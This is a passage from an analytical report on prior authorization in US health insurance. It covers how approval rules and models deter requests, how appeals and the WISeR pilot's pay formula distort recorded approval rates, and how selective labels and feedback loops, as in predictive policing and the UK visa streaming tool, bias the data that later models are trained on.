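Medicare's limit on physical therapy provides more direct evidence, because the billing records show what providers tried to bill as well as what Medicare paid. In 2006, Medicare capped each patient's therapy at $1,740 a year, or about 11 weeks of care, and let providers claim exceptions for documented medical need. Providers billed after treating the patient, so this was not prior authorization, but they faced a similar choice between stopping and asking for more.

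*Screening Through Soft Spending Limits* (Gandhi and Shi, 2025) found that Medicare's cap on therapy spending reduced that spending by about 8%. Of the patients whom the cap stopped in the last week before they reached it, 42% never tried to exceed it, and Medicare refused the other 58%. When everyone who stopped up to three weeks before the cap is included, the share who never tried rises to 53%.

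Gandhi and Shi estimated each patient's need from the amount of therapy that similar patients had received before the cap. Medicare was more likely to refuse patients with low estimated need, but the increase in patients who stopped without asking was about the same at every level of need. Clinicians and patients had already tended to stop earlier when need was low, and the cap did not strengthen this tendency.

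This evidence fits the row in which clinicians drop requests at random better than the row in which they drop the weaker half. If deterrence generally works this way, an insurer cannot rely on a rising approval rate to detect it. Gandhi and Shi found no increase in hospital stays, emergency visits or opioid prescriptions among patients the cap affected. However, billing records would not show more pain or less mobility unless the patient sought further care.

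Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, reached a similar conclusion about drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in Pennsylvania's Medicaid program. Some plans required prior authorization only for children below or above a certain age, which varied by plan. The researchers compared children just on either side of a cutoff, with plans without that cutoff as a control, and estimated that prior authorization reduced use of the drugs by 14.7%.

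Alpert and Sun also obtained the plans' approval criteria through freedom-of-information requests. A child who meets the criteria should get approval once the doctor sends the documents, so any fall in use among these children must come from the effort of requesting approval. Among children who don't meet the criteria, refusals also reduce use. Alpert and Sun concluded that the effort of requesting approval explained more of the overall reduction than the criteria did.

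Doctors with many patients who needed permission cut back on prescribing to those patients more than doctors with few did, but Alpert and Sun found no sign that they prescribed less to patients in plans without the restriction. A model that makes one insurer's approvals harder to get may therefore change the requests that insurer receives without changing what the same doctors order for other patients.

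### A review that cannot refuse

Early evaluations of utilization review could not separate these effects. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) describes a literature made up mostly of marketing materials, press releases and reports to clients. One review company's client saw hospital days fall from 579 to 389 per 1,000 people within two years, but hospital use was falling in general. At Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, hospital days fell by 24% between 1983 and 1985 among members with utilization management and by 12% among those in the traditional plan without it.

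In a 1989 trial in New York City, half the members of a health plan got real utilization review and the other half got sham review, which followed the usual steps but approved every request. *Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan* (Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues, 1995) compares the trial with earlier findings that hospital admissions and days fell when insurers introduced review.

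The effect that such a trial measures depends on what the doctors in the sham group know. If they believe the review is real, they have the same forms to fill in and the same reasons to hold back a doubtful request as doctors whose patients are in the other group. Deterrence is then equal in both groups, so the difference between them measures the effect of the reviewers' actual decisions. If doctors in the sham group know that approval is automatic, they have less reason to hold back, and the difference also includes some deterrence.

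When doctors do not know which group their patients are in, equal use of care in the two groups would not show that utilization review has no effect. Review could have reduced care in both groups simply because doctors expected it. Measuring that effect would require a third group with no review.

### Checks that come after the care

Deterrence can be large even when the insurer reviews claims only after paying them. Medicare hires private firms to audit past hospital stays and reclaim payments for those they judge unnecessary. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2023) compared neighboring hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between these firms' territories, since some firms audited much more aggressively than others. Hospitals where the share of admissions audited in 2011 was one percentage point higher admitted about 2% fewer Medicare patients by the following year. Deterred admissions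 accounted for 89% of Medicare's savings, and reclaimed payments accounted for the other 11%.

Admissions stayed low in 2014 and 2015, although the firms had greatly reduced their audits by then. Requests might likewise stay low long after an insurer relaxes a strict approval model.

The admissions that hospitals gave up seem to have been of low value. Shi used a rule that barred audits of patients whose time in the hospital crossed two midnights, which left patients who arrived just after midnight more exposed to audits than those who arrived just before. Hospitals became less likely to admit the after-midnight patients, but those patients were no more likely to return within 30 days. Deterrence looks better here than it did under the therapy cap. One possible reason is that hospitals invested in better ways to tell which admissions Medicare would consider necessary, while small therapy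 practices may have just stopped at the limit.

Refusals can also reduce the number of patients a doctor is willing to see. *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, by Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, examined billing for 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015. Insurers initially refused to pay for at least one service in 24% of Medicaid claims, compared with 6.7% in Medicare and 4.1% in commercial insurance. Doctors lost about 18% of the value of a typical Medicaid visit to payments they never collected and the cost of pursuing payment.

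To see how doctors responded to Medicaid billing problems, Dunn and colleagues followed those who moved between states where the problems differed. When the share of a visit's value lost to these problems rose by about ten percentage points, doctors became 0.8 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid patients. A comparison of clinics that the same medical group ran in different states put the drop at 1.5 points. These effects are small for any one doctor but comparable to those of typical differences in Medicaid fees.

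These figures cover refusals to pay for completed care, so they don't carry over directly to prior authorization. But they show a loss that no study of requests would detect, because a practice never draws up a treatment plan for a patient it turns away, and its approval rate may not change.

### Showing the clinician a predicted denial

Software companies also sell denial predictors to clinics, which estimate how likely the insurer is to refuse a request before the clinic submits it. The effect depends heavily on what the clinic sees. A clinic that sees only a 30% chance of approval may drop the request, whereas one told that the file lacks a physical therapy note may add the note. In the invented example, 175 injections are approved in the first case and 245 in the second, although the approval rate is 70% in both.

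When a clinic drops a request because of a warning, it also never finds out whether the warning was right. If the predictor underestimates the chance of approval for some group of patients and clinics follow its advice, the insurer never receives the requests whose approval would reveal the error.

The theory of how people adapt to a model is more developed than the evidence on these products. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews work that treats the problem as a game. The institution commits to a rule, and each applicant then decides which version of their file to submit. An applicant whose original file is x submits the version x′ that maximizes value(x′) − cost(x, x′), which is the value of the result minus the cost of changing the file.

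Suppose an insurer automatically approves requests that score 0.80 or more, and automatic approval saves a clinic $30 worth of time. If raising a score by 0.01 costs $2 in staff time, the clinic will rework requests that score from 0.65 up to 0.80. A small practice that spends $5 for the same increase will rework only those that score from 0.74 up to 0.80. Requests then cluster just above 0.80, and two equally sick patients get different answers because one attends a better-staffed clinic.

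Gandhi and Shi found that, after accounting for need, Medicare was 12.7 percentage points more likely to refuse patients of small therapy providers than patients of large ones. Large providers were much more likely to declare that they had the supporting documents. Both learned to do this with practice, but the large ones gained experience faster because they had more patients near the limit.

Podimata distinguishes gaming, which changes the score without changing what the score is supposed to measure, from genuine improvement, such as a student studying more to win a place. Medical requests often fit neither description. Adding a true but missing note makes the insurer's file more accurate without making the patient any more suitable for the injection, while exaggerating the patient's pain makes the file less accurate. Both requests count as successes in the approval model's data, so the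 next version is trained to favor whatever the two files have in common.

Most of the models that Podimata reviews assume that applicants know the decision rule, although they seldom do. A denial predictor gives clinics some of that knowledge by estimating how the insurer decides. The closest evidence on what clinics do with such knowledge is Shi's finding about "medical necessity checking" software, which compares a patient's record with an insurer's rules while staff are deciding on care. In 2010, 59% of the hospitals had it, and a one-percentage-point increase in the audit rate made a hospital 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade it in 2012. Hospitals that already had the software accounted for the fall in admissions among patients who arrived after midnight.

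However, that software applies stated rules, and Shi did not assign it at random. None of the studies described here varied whether clinicians saw a predicted denial. They show that clinicians respond to the prospect of refusal and to the work of making a request, but not how much seeing a prediction would add to those effects. To find out, a vendor could calculate a prediction for every draft request, show it to a random half of clinicians, and compare how many drafts in each group are never submitted.

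### When software writes the request

Sun, Alpert and Jeon, in *From Gatekeeping to Audits*, note that providers increasingly use generative AI to submit prior authorization requests while insurers use it to decide them. This changes one part of Podimata's calculation, the effort of reworking a request. If a program can draft a thorough request in seconds, many more requests become worth reworking, and small clinics may catch up with large ones.

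Brot and colleagues point out that a prior authorization form conveys information through both the answers and the doctor's willingness to spend time on it. In the years they studied, clinics mostly sent these forms by fax. A doctor who completes a tedious form probably thinks that the patient really needs the drug. Prior authorization partly depends on this signal, which is weak when a form takes no effort to complete.

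The approval rate could fall as a result, even if every request is better written. Suppose clinicians have been sending only the 250 stronger type B requests, of which reviewers approve 175. Once AI does the paperwork, they also send the 250 weaker ones, and better drafting raises their chance of approval from 30% to 40%. Reviewers now approve 275 of 500, so the approval rate drops from 70% to 55%, even though 100 more patients get an injection.

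Those extra injections are a gain if they are medically justified. The Pennsylvania results suggest that some would be, since the effort of requesting approval kept ADHD drugs from children who met the plans' own criteria. But an insurer that saw only the falling approval rate could conclude that clinicians had become careless and set its model to examine more requests closely.

### Gold cards

Gold carding exempts clinicians with good approval records from the paperwork, so the paperwork no longer deters them from making requests. The exemption also gives clinicians just short of the threshold a reason to avoid doubtful requests until they qualify.

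Suppose an insurer gives a gold card to any clinician with an approval rate of at least 90% over a year. A clinician has 80 patients whose requests each have a 95% chance of approval and 20 whose requests each have a 50% chance. If the clinician sends all 100 requests, reviewers approve about 86, which is below the threshold. If the clinician holds back ten of the doubtful requests, reviewers approve about 81 of 90, and the clinician qualifies. About five of the ten patients whose requests were held back would have had their treatment approved.

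Doctors whose patients have unusual or complicated conditions would have to hold back more requests to reach the same approval rate, and some could not reach it. The rate reflects both how predictable a doctor's requests are and how sound the doctor's judgment is. A doctor who requests only treatments that insurers always cover can earn the card more easily than one who makes good decisions in hard cases.

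Once the clinician has the card, the incentive may reverse. If the exemption is permanent, the clinician can order the doubtful treatments freely, and the ten patients may get their treatment a year late. If the insurer renews the card by checking a sample of past orders, the clinician has reason to stay cautious for as long as they want to keep it. An insurer could reduce the problem by judging clinicians on whether an independent reviewer agrees with their decisions in comparable cases, including decisions not to treat, rather than on their approval rate.

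## What patients do after a denial or a delay

When an insurer refuses a request, the patient can appeal, pay for the treatment, accept a substitute or give up. A patient still waiting for an answer has the same choices except the appeal, because there is no decision to challenge yet.

### Appeal, pay, switch or give up

A patient who appeals asks the insurer to reconsider. An appeal is the only one of these responses that can change the original request's label from "denied" to "approved".

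| What the patient does | What the insurer records |
|---|---|
| Appeals and wins | A denial, later reversed |
| Appeals and loses | A denial, upheld |
| Pays for the treatment | A denial |
| Accepts a substitute | A denial, and sometimes a new request that the insurer approves |
| Gives up | A denial |

A patient who gives up from exhaustion leaves the same record as one who accepts that the treatment was unnecessary. If developers assume that an unchallenged denial was correct, they will count both as cases the model got right. They will also count a patient who pays for the treatment and does well on it, since the insurer receives no bill and may never find out.

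In the invented example, reviewers deny 250 type B requests, at least 100 of which independent clinicians would judge appropriate. If patients appeal 10% of the denials (25) and win 80% of those appeals (20), the recorded approval rate rises from 50% to 54%. That is still far below the 70% that the clinicians would approve, and at least 80 appropriate requests remain recorded as denials.

The insurer could point out that 90% of these patients never objected, and a critic could reply that 80% of the appealed denials turned out to be wrong. Neither figure gives the true error rate, which is 40% if 100 of the 250 denials were wrong.

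Appealed cases are not a random sample of denials. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, or more at stake, or a relative or clinician with time to help. An appeal can also succeed because it includes a document the first reviewer never saw, in which case the denial may have been reasonable at the time.

Insurers can't tell from their records which patients gave up, so most figures on abandoned treatment come from doctors. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, 82% said they had seen patients abandon treatment because of authorization problems. These are self-reports, and the association represents doctors, who bear much of the paperwork. The 82% is also a share of doctors rather than patients, so a doctor who remembers one such patient counts the same as a doctor who sees one every week.

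### What federal inspectors found in 2026

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, citing KFF, notes that patients appeal only a small percentage of Medicare Advantage denials and that insurers reverse the vast majority of the denials that are appealed. In June 2026 the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) published more detailed figures for post-acute care, using June 2024 data from 19 large insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions, and inpatient rehabilitation.

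KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes the main results. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
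| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals against nursing facility denials succeeded more than twice as often as appeals against other denials. But patients who were refused a nursing facility appealed less often, so appeals reversed a similar share of all denials in each row. More than four in five denials stood in every row.

These figures are consistent with a wide range of error rates. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the nursing facility denials were wrong. If all the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, the share would be 99%. The inspectors concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and were concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

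Even the lower limit of 17% is uncertain, because an insurer may reverse a denial that it still believes was correct. KFF explains that if an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, an independent body reviews the decision. If that body disagrees, the result counts against the plan's star rating, a public measure of its quality. When few patients appeal, an insurer may prefer to give in to those who do.

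When inspectors choose which denials to check, the results don't depend on who appeals. The inspectors' earlier check of denials from 2019, described above, found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. That check covered all kinds of care, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the 95%, but it shows that the error rate among denials and the success rate of appeals can differ widely.

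Insurers refused between 0.4% and 23% of nursing facility requests, and between 14% and 86% of rehabilitation appeals succeeded, depending on the insurer. MedCity News (2026) reports that CVS denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% for the other insurers. Differences in patients might explain part of this variation, and the inspectors recommended that Medicare's regulator find out whether they do.

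naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, processed half of all the nursing facility requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures cover the contractor's decisions as a whole and don't isolate the effect of any software.

Insurers and their contractors also denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. By then, naviHealth had dropped its special routing rule for most of these residents.

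An initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Many Medicare Advantage patients pay a daily charge while they wait in the hospital. During those days a patient may recover enough to go home, or a tired family may take the patient home anyway. Either way, the family has little reason to continue an appeal, and the denial stands.

Patients already in a facility may have to appeal again after winning, since the insurer can issue a new notice ending coverage. They have to win every appeal to stay. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reproduces a letter in which the senators ask Humana how many patients won an appeal and then received another such notice, and how soon. They sent similar letters to CVS and UnitedHealthcare.

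### Predicting who will appeal

UnitedHealthcare's working group on appeals met on December 7, 2022. According to emails that the Senate subcommittee obtained, the group's stated goal was "making the correct decision early in the process", so that patients would not need to appeal and the company would not have to reverse its decisions. Staff discussed collecting better clinical information at the start and using machine learning to identify cases that might lead to an appeal.

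The first idea had a practical reason, since about 15% of naviHealth's prior authorizations still came through UnitedHealthcare's main website, which lacked the checklist that naviHealth's own site used to prompt clinicians for missing information. At a follow-up meeting in January 2023, staff noted a high level of appeals and reversals in post-acute care. They asked whether they could use a model to flag likely appeals, identify what was driving them, and find ways clinical review might "change the outcome of the appeal".

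The subcommittee suspected that the company wanted to correct the decisions that patients were likely to challenge, rather than wrongful denials in general. The emails show a model under discussion rather than a finished one, and their wording is consistent with several quite different uses.

Suppose an insurer could predict perfectly which 25 of the 250 type B denials would lead patients to appeal, and which 20 of those appeals would succeed. Assume 100 of the 250 requests were appropriate, including those 20.

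| What the insurer does with the prediction | Initial denials | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Appropriate requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 80 |
| Approves the 20 requests that would win on appeal | 230 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 80 |
| Defends its denials better and wins half of those 20 appeals | 250 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 90 |
| Finds what went wrong in the 20 and corrects it in all 100 | 150 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

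In the second row, 20 patients benefit by getting their injections without the delay and effort of an appeal. The other 80 are no better off, yet the insurer now appears to make no mistakes because its reversal rate is zero. The rate is also zero in the last row, where the insurer has corrected every wrongful denial. An outsider who saw only the reversal rate could not tell these two insurers apart.

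The second use would also favor people who are good at appealing. If the model learned that requests from a certain hospital usually led to appeals, the insurer would review that hospital's requests more carefully than requests for equally sick patients elsewhere.

Humana tried to strengthen its denials without using predictions. In 2019 it changed the templates that reviewers used to explain their decisions, and a lead medical director wrote that some of the changes would help the company "to uphold a denial on appeal". A better explanation can also expose a weak decision. However, if appeals fail because the insurer words its refusals better, a falling reversal rate does not mean that the refusals have become more accurate.

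Appeals are an imperfect check on the first decision, but they let the insurer find errors without searching for them. A model that removes the likely appeals also removes many of the corrected labels that developers could use for training. To replace those labels, the insurer would need to send a random sample of denials to independent reviewers.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorization under a payment scheme in which it matters a great deal whether patients give up. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including epidural steroid injections into the spine.

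Six private companies review the requests, one in each state. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes how they work. Clinicians can ask for permission in advance, or give the treatment and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company uses software to process the request, but its clinicians must review the case before it issues a refusal. The company is normally supposed to answer within three days.

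After a refusal, a clinician can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. A formal appeal is possible only if the clinician gives the treatment anyway and Medicare denies the claim, so someone has to risk paying for the treatment first.

For each refusal that counts, CMS pays the company

payment = 0.25 × benchmark × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier.

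The benchmark is roughly what Medicare typically pays for the service in that area. The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot began. The quality multiplier is 1.00, 0.95 or 0.90. With a hypothetical benchmark of $1,000, a discount of 5% and the top quality score, the company earns $237.50.

| What happens after the refusal | Company's pay |
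|---|---|
| The clinician resubmits within 120 days and the company approves | $0 |
| The clinician treats the patient and wins an appeal over the claim | $0 |
| The clinician treats the patient but nobody wins an appeal | $237.50 |
| The patient accepts a different treatment | $237.50 |
| The patient gives up | $237.50 |

If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the company, CMS takes the money back. But the company keeps its pay when a patient with a valid request gives up, just as it does when the refusal was correct. Suppose the company wrongly refuses 100 requests, and clinicians get 65 of those decisions reversed. The company earns nothing from the 65 and $8,312.50 from the other 35.

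The quality score limits this incentive only slightly. A company that drops from the top score to the bottom loses 10% of its pay, which it could recover with about 11% more paid refusals. CMS can respond more strongly by demanding a corrective plan or withholding payment.

The guide also requires companies to suggest suitable alternatives when they refuse a request. It describes optional software that steers clinicians toward evidence-based care while they fill in the form. This could spare patients a refusal, but under the payment formula the company earns nothing when a clinician changes course before sending the request, so it earns more by waiting for the request and refusing it.

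Clinicians can earn an exemption by sending at least ten requests in an assessment period and getting at least 90% of them approved. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026. Companies receive no prior authorization pay for refusing requests from exempt clinicians, so they lose that reason to refuse.

In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the legal status of the WISeR pilot. It noted that the companies' pay is "calculated from requests that did not result in a paid claim", whereas CMS pays Medicare's regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. GAO concluded that the health department should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before the notice took effect. The department replied that the notice was only guidance and that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers.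 GAO considered the pilot's ultimate effect on coverage decisions unclear.

### Denials and delays in the released records

Much of what the public knows about WISeR's first months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the payment scheme. In September 2026 EFF released about 1,000 pages of government records. Two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington, had refused more requests than it had approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

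The Texas figures look less severe. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. Physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first, which suggests they did more than confirm the initial result.

According to AASM, EFF's complaint compares the Texas rates with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage. But WISeR covers only services that the government already suspects are overused, so one would expect a lower approval rate. A closer comparison is the 22.9% denial rate in traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs.

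A second release, in October, contained letters in which CMS questioned four of the six companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes a February letter in which CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. In March, CMS told Virtix that it had received blank or incomplete letters and seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules.

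Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews had not suffered. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* reports that the company's average response time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. The company attributes most refusals to incomplete documentation, and stresses that its AI can approve requests but not refuse them.

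A patient can wait a long time even when a company responds quickly to each request. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) describes companies meeting the deadline by initially refusing a request, which forces the clinician to resubmit it. For example, a company might refuse a request in half a day, wait three weeks for the clinic to resubmit it, and then approve it in half a day. Its average response time would be half a day, but the patient would have waited 22 days.

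In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks for approval alone. The hospitals have an interest in the result, as do the Ohio clinicians who told CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited. But CMS confirmed in its own letters that delays were serious in the early months.

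Some patients drop out without being refused. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma who has driven two and a half hours every quarter for an epidural injection. In February his clinic told him that he now needed approval. He made a second trip to get the injection, and the clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt. He hasn't gone. If the clinic never sends another request, WISeR's figures won't show that he stopped.

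CMS defends the pilot as a way to reduce wasteful or unsupported care while leaving Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. When Think Global Health asked about denials for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, two of the companies, Cohere and Humata, referred it to CMS for the data. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The pilot was still running in early December, under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11.

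Hanson points out that the CMS letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed or how they fared afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients the companies refused, including those who never resubmitted, and compare their pain and mobility with those of similar patients in other states.

The records that EFF has described also don't show whether any company retrains its software on WISeR decisions. This matters particularly in Ohio, where Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the full version was ready. If Innovaccer did this and later trained a model on the results, the model would learn from approvals that nobody had examined.

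## How decisions become the next model's training data

An insurer has to answer every request it receives, so when developers retrain its approval model, every answered request has a label. But the label "approved" may come from a careful review, a hurried one, or an automatic approval that no person looked at. If the old model's score determined which of these a request got, that score also influenced the label the new model learns from.

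A lender wants to predict repayment, but only people who get a loan can repay one, so it has no record of whether refused applicants would have repaid. An insurer that trained a model on medical results would have the same gap in its data. Whether a spinal injection relieved a patient's pain is a closer measure of the request's merit than a reviewer's decision is, but the insurer would know the result only for patients who got the injection.

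### Results that exist only for the approved

This is the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem to 1983 work in medical statistics on diagnostic tests, whose accuracy is easy to misjudge if doctors confirm the disease only in patients they select for further testing.

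The notation in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the gap easy to see. Let Y* be the result an applicant would have if approved (1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting), and let Z be 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it refuses. The lender records

Y = Z × Y*.

A refused applicant's recorded outcome (Y) is 0 whether or not they would have repaid the loan (Y*). A lender that stored these outcomes but lost the record of its decisions (Z) would count everyone it refused as a defaulter.

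Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender approves 600, and 540 of those repay. The repayment rate among borrowers is 90%. Among all applicants, it could be anywhere from 54%, if everyone refused would have defaulted, to 94%, if they would all have repaid. Collecting more records in the same way would not narrow this range.

To get a single figure, the lender must estimate how the refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method assumes that applicants with the same recorded details would repay at the same rate whether or not the lender approved them. That assumption fails if a loan officer refuses people for reasons that aren't recorded. The method also assumes that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because people whom experts always refuse never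 appear in the labeled data.

### Missing and altered records

Prior authorization data have gaps of their own, although every request that gets an answer has a label.

| What happens | What the insurer's records hold | Likely effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician decides not to ask | Nothing | It learns only from patients whose clinicians still ask |
| A clinician withdraws a request | Perhaps a request with no decision | A probable refusal drops out of the data |
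| A patient does not appeal a wrong denial | "Denied" | It learns the denial as a correct answer |
| A clinician rewrites a request until it passes | A denial and an approval, or only the approval | It learns to favor the wording that passed |
| The insurer approves without review | "Approved" | It learns that a reviewer would have approved |

Insurers rarely publish how they treat withdrawn or rewritten requests in training data, so the last column lists possible errors rather than observed ones. Small choices about how to count these requests can matter a good deal. In the invented example, reviewers approve 250 of 500 type B requests. Suppose clinicians withdraw 60 of the other 250 before the insurer reaches a decision. If developers count the withdrawals as denials, the approval rate is 50%. If they delete the withdrawn requests, the rate is 57% (250 of 440), even though the reviewers'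 decisions are the same.

Now suppose nobody withdraws anything, but clinicians add a missing note to 50 of the 250 denied requests and resubmit them, and 40 are approved. An insurer that keeps only the final version of each request records 290 approvals out of 500, or 58%. It also loses the 50 failed first versions, which were its best evidence of how the note affects approval. An insurer that keeps both versions records 290 approvals out of 550, or 53%, and its next model can learn from the differences between them.

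Some tools also learn from whether staff accept their output. Mello and colleagues warn that insurance claims staff often lack clinical expertise and time, so they may struggle to spot errors. When staff accept a mistake, the tool learns to treat it as correct.

A past decision can become one of the next model's inputs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performativity, calls this a feature feedback loop. For example, if a model uses the number of earlier denials to score a patient, each denial lowers the patient's next score.

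### Patrols and the records they create

The best-known mathematical model of such a loop comes from policing. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that predicts where police will find crime. Officers go to the predicted locations, the incidents they discover are added to the data, and the software uses that data to make its next predictions.

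Suppose an urn holds one red ball for each recorded incident in area A and one black ball for each in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers an incident there, the officer adds another ball of the same color. The two areas have the same amount of crime and, to keep the example short, every visit turns up an incident. The urn starts with one ball of each color, and the first four draws might go like this.

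| Day | Chance of patrolling A | Area drawn | Red balls afterwards | Black balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | B | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | A | 4 | 2 |

On the fifth day the officer has a 67% chance of going to A, although the areas are identical. Later draws don't tend to bring the chance back to 50%. It eventually settles at a value that depends on luck in the early draws, and from this starting point every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely. A longer history reduces the role of luck but preserves any old imbalance, so an urn that starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones will probably stay near 90% red.

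If crime rates differ between two areas, the loop exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues proved that when a visit discovers an incident 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, police in their urn model eventually go only to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them there.

That result describes the limit, which the urn can approach very slowly. Under the same rules, an urn with 100 balls of each color would typically need more than three trillion recorded incidents before B's share reached 90%. With rates this close, the police's initial records matter much more than the one-point difference.

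The feedback loop is faster when the incident rates are further apart and when the software discards old data. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, one area had 3.69 incidents a day and another had 2.82, so a proportional split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first. Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate software that trains only on recent records. Within 1,000 days, the simulation was converging on sending every patrol to the first area.

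Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because residents can report a crime wherever the police are. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered incidents equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. For the two Oakland areas, their formula gives the first area a share of about 60% instead of 56.7%.

The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the incidents discovered in places that police visit more often. If officers go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the software discards 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The chance that a day adds a red ball (for A) is then 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate, and the chance that it adds a black ball (for B) is 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate. The patrol shares cancel out, so the records build up in proportion to crime. In the simulations, this brought the shares of red and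 black balls roughly into line with the two areas' shares of crime.

Part of this also applies to approvals. Suppose reviewers would deny 30% of injection requests of either type, A or B. The insurer sends all 500 type B requests to a reviewer but only 50 of the 500 type A requests, and approves the other 450 automatically. Its records then show 150 denials for type B and 15 for type A, or 30% and 3%. If developers exclude the 450 automatic approvals, both rates are 30%. To do this, they need a field that shows how the insurer decided each request, and at least some type A requests must reach a reviewer.

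An insurer also has an advantage over the police in the urn model, who only count incidents. It knows how many requests it received and can calculate a rate, so more reviewing doesn't have to make type B look worse. However, a request that isn't reviewed results in an approval, whereas an area that isn't patrolled produces no discoveries.

The analogy fails when the reviewers' decisions may be wrong. In the urn model, officers discover crime at its true rate, but close scrutiny may lead a reviewer to refuse a request that deserved approval. Reweighting the records would then give a better estimate of the reviewers' habits, but not of which requests deserve approval. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may not work once recorded incidents stop tracking the true crime rate.

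### The British visa streaming tool

In one British government system, visa refusals counted directly toward the scrutiny of future applications. For years the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, used a "streaming tool" to rate each visa application green, amber or red. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that caseworkers were supposed to examine red applications more closely, and had to justify any decision to approve one to a more senior officer.

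Applicants whose nationality was on a "suspect" list automatically got a red rating. A nationality could be listed for a high number of "adverse events", such as visa overstays or unauthorized work, and refused visa applications also counted as adverse events. Refusals could therefore keep a nationality on the list, so that its next applicants were also rated red, and officials refused red applications far more often.

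About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. At those rates, 1,000 green applications would add about 5 adverse events and 1,000 red ones about 514, even if no visitor broke a rule. A list and a rule for adding to it were enough to create this loop without machine learning.

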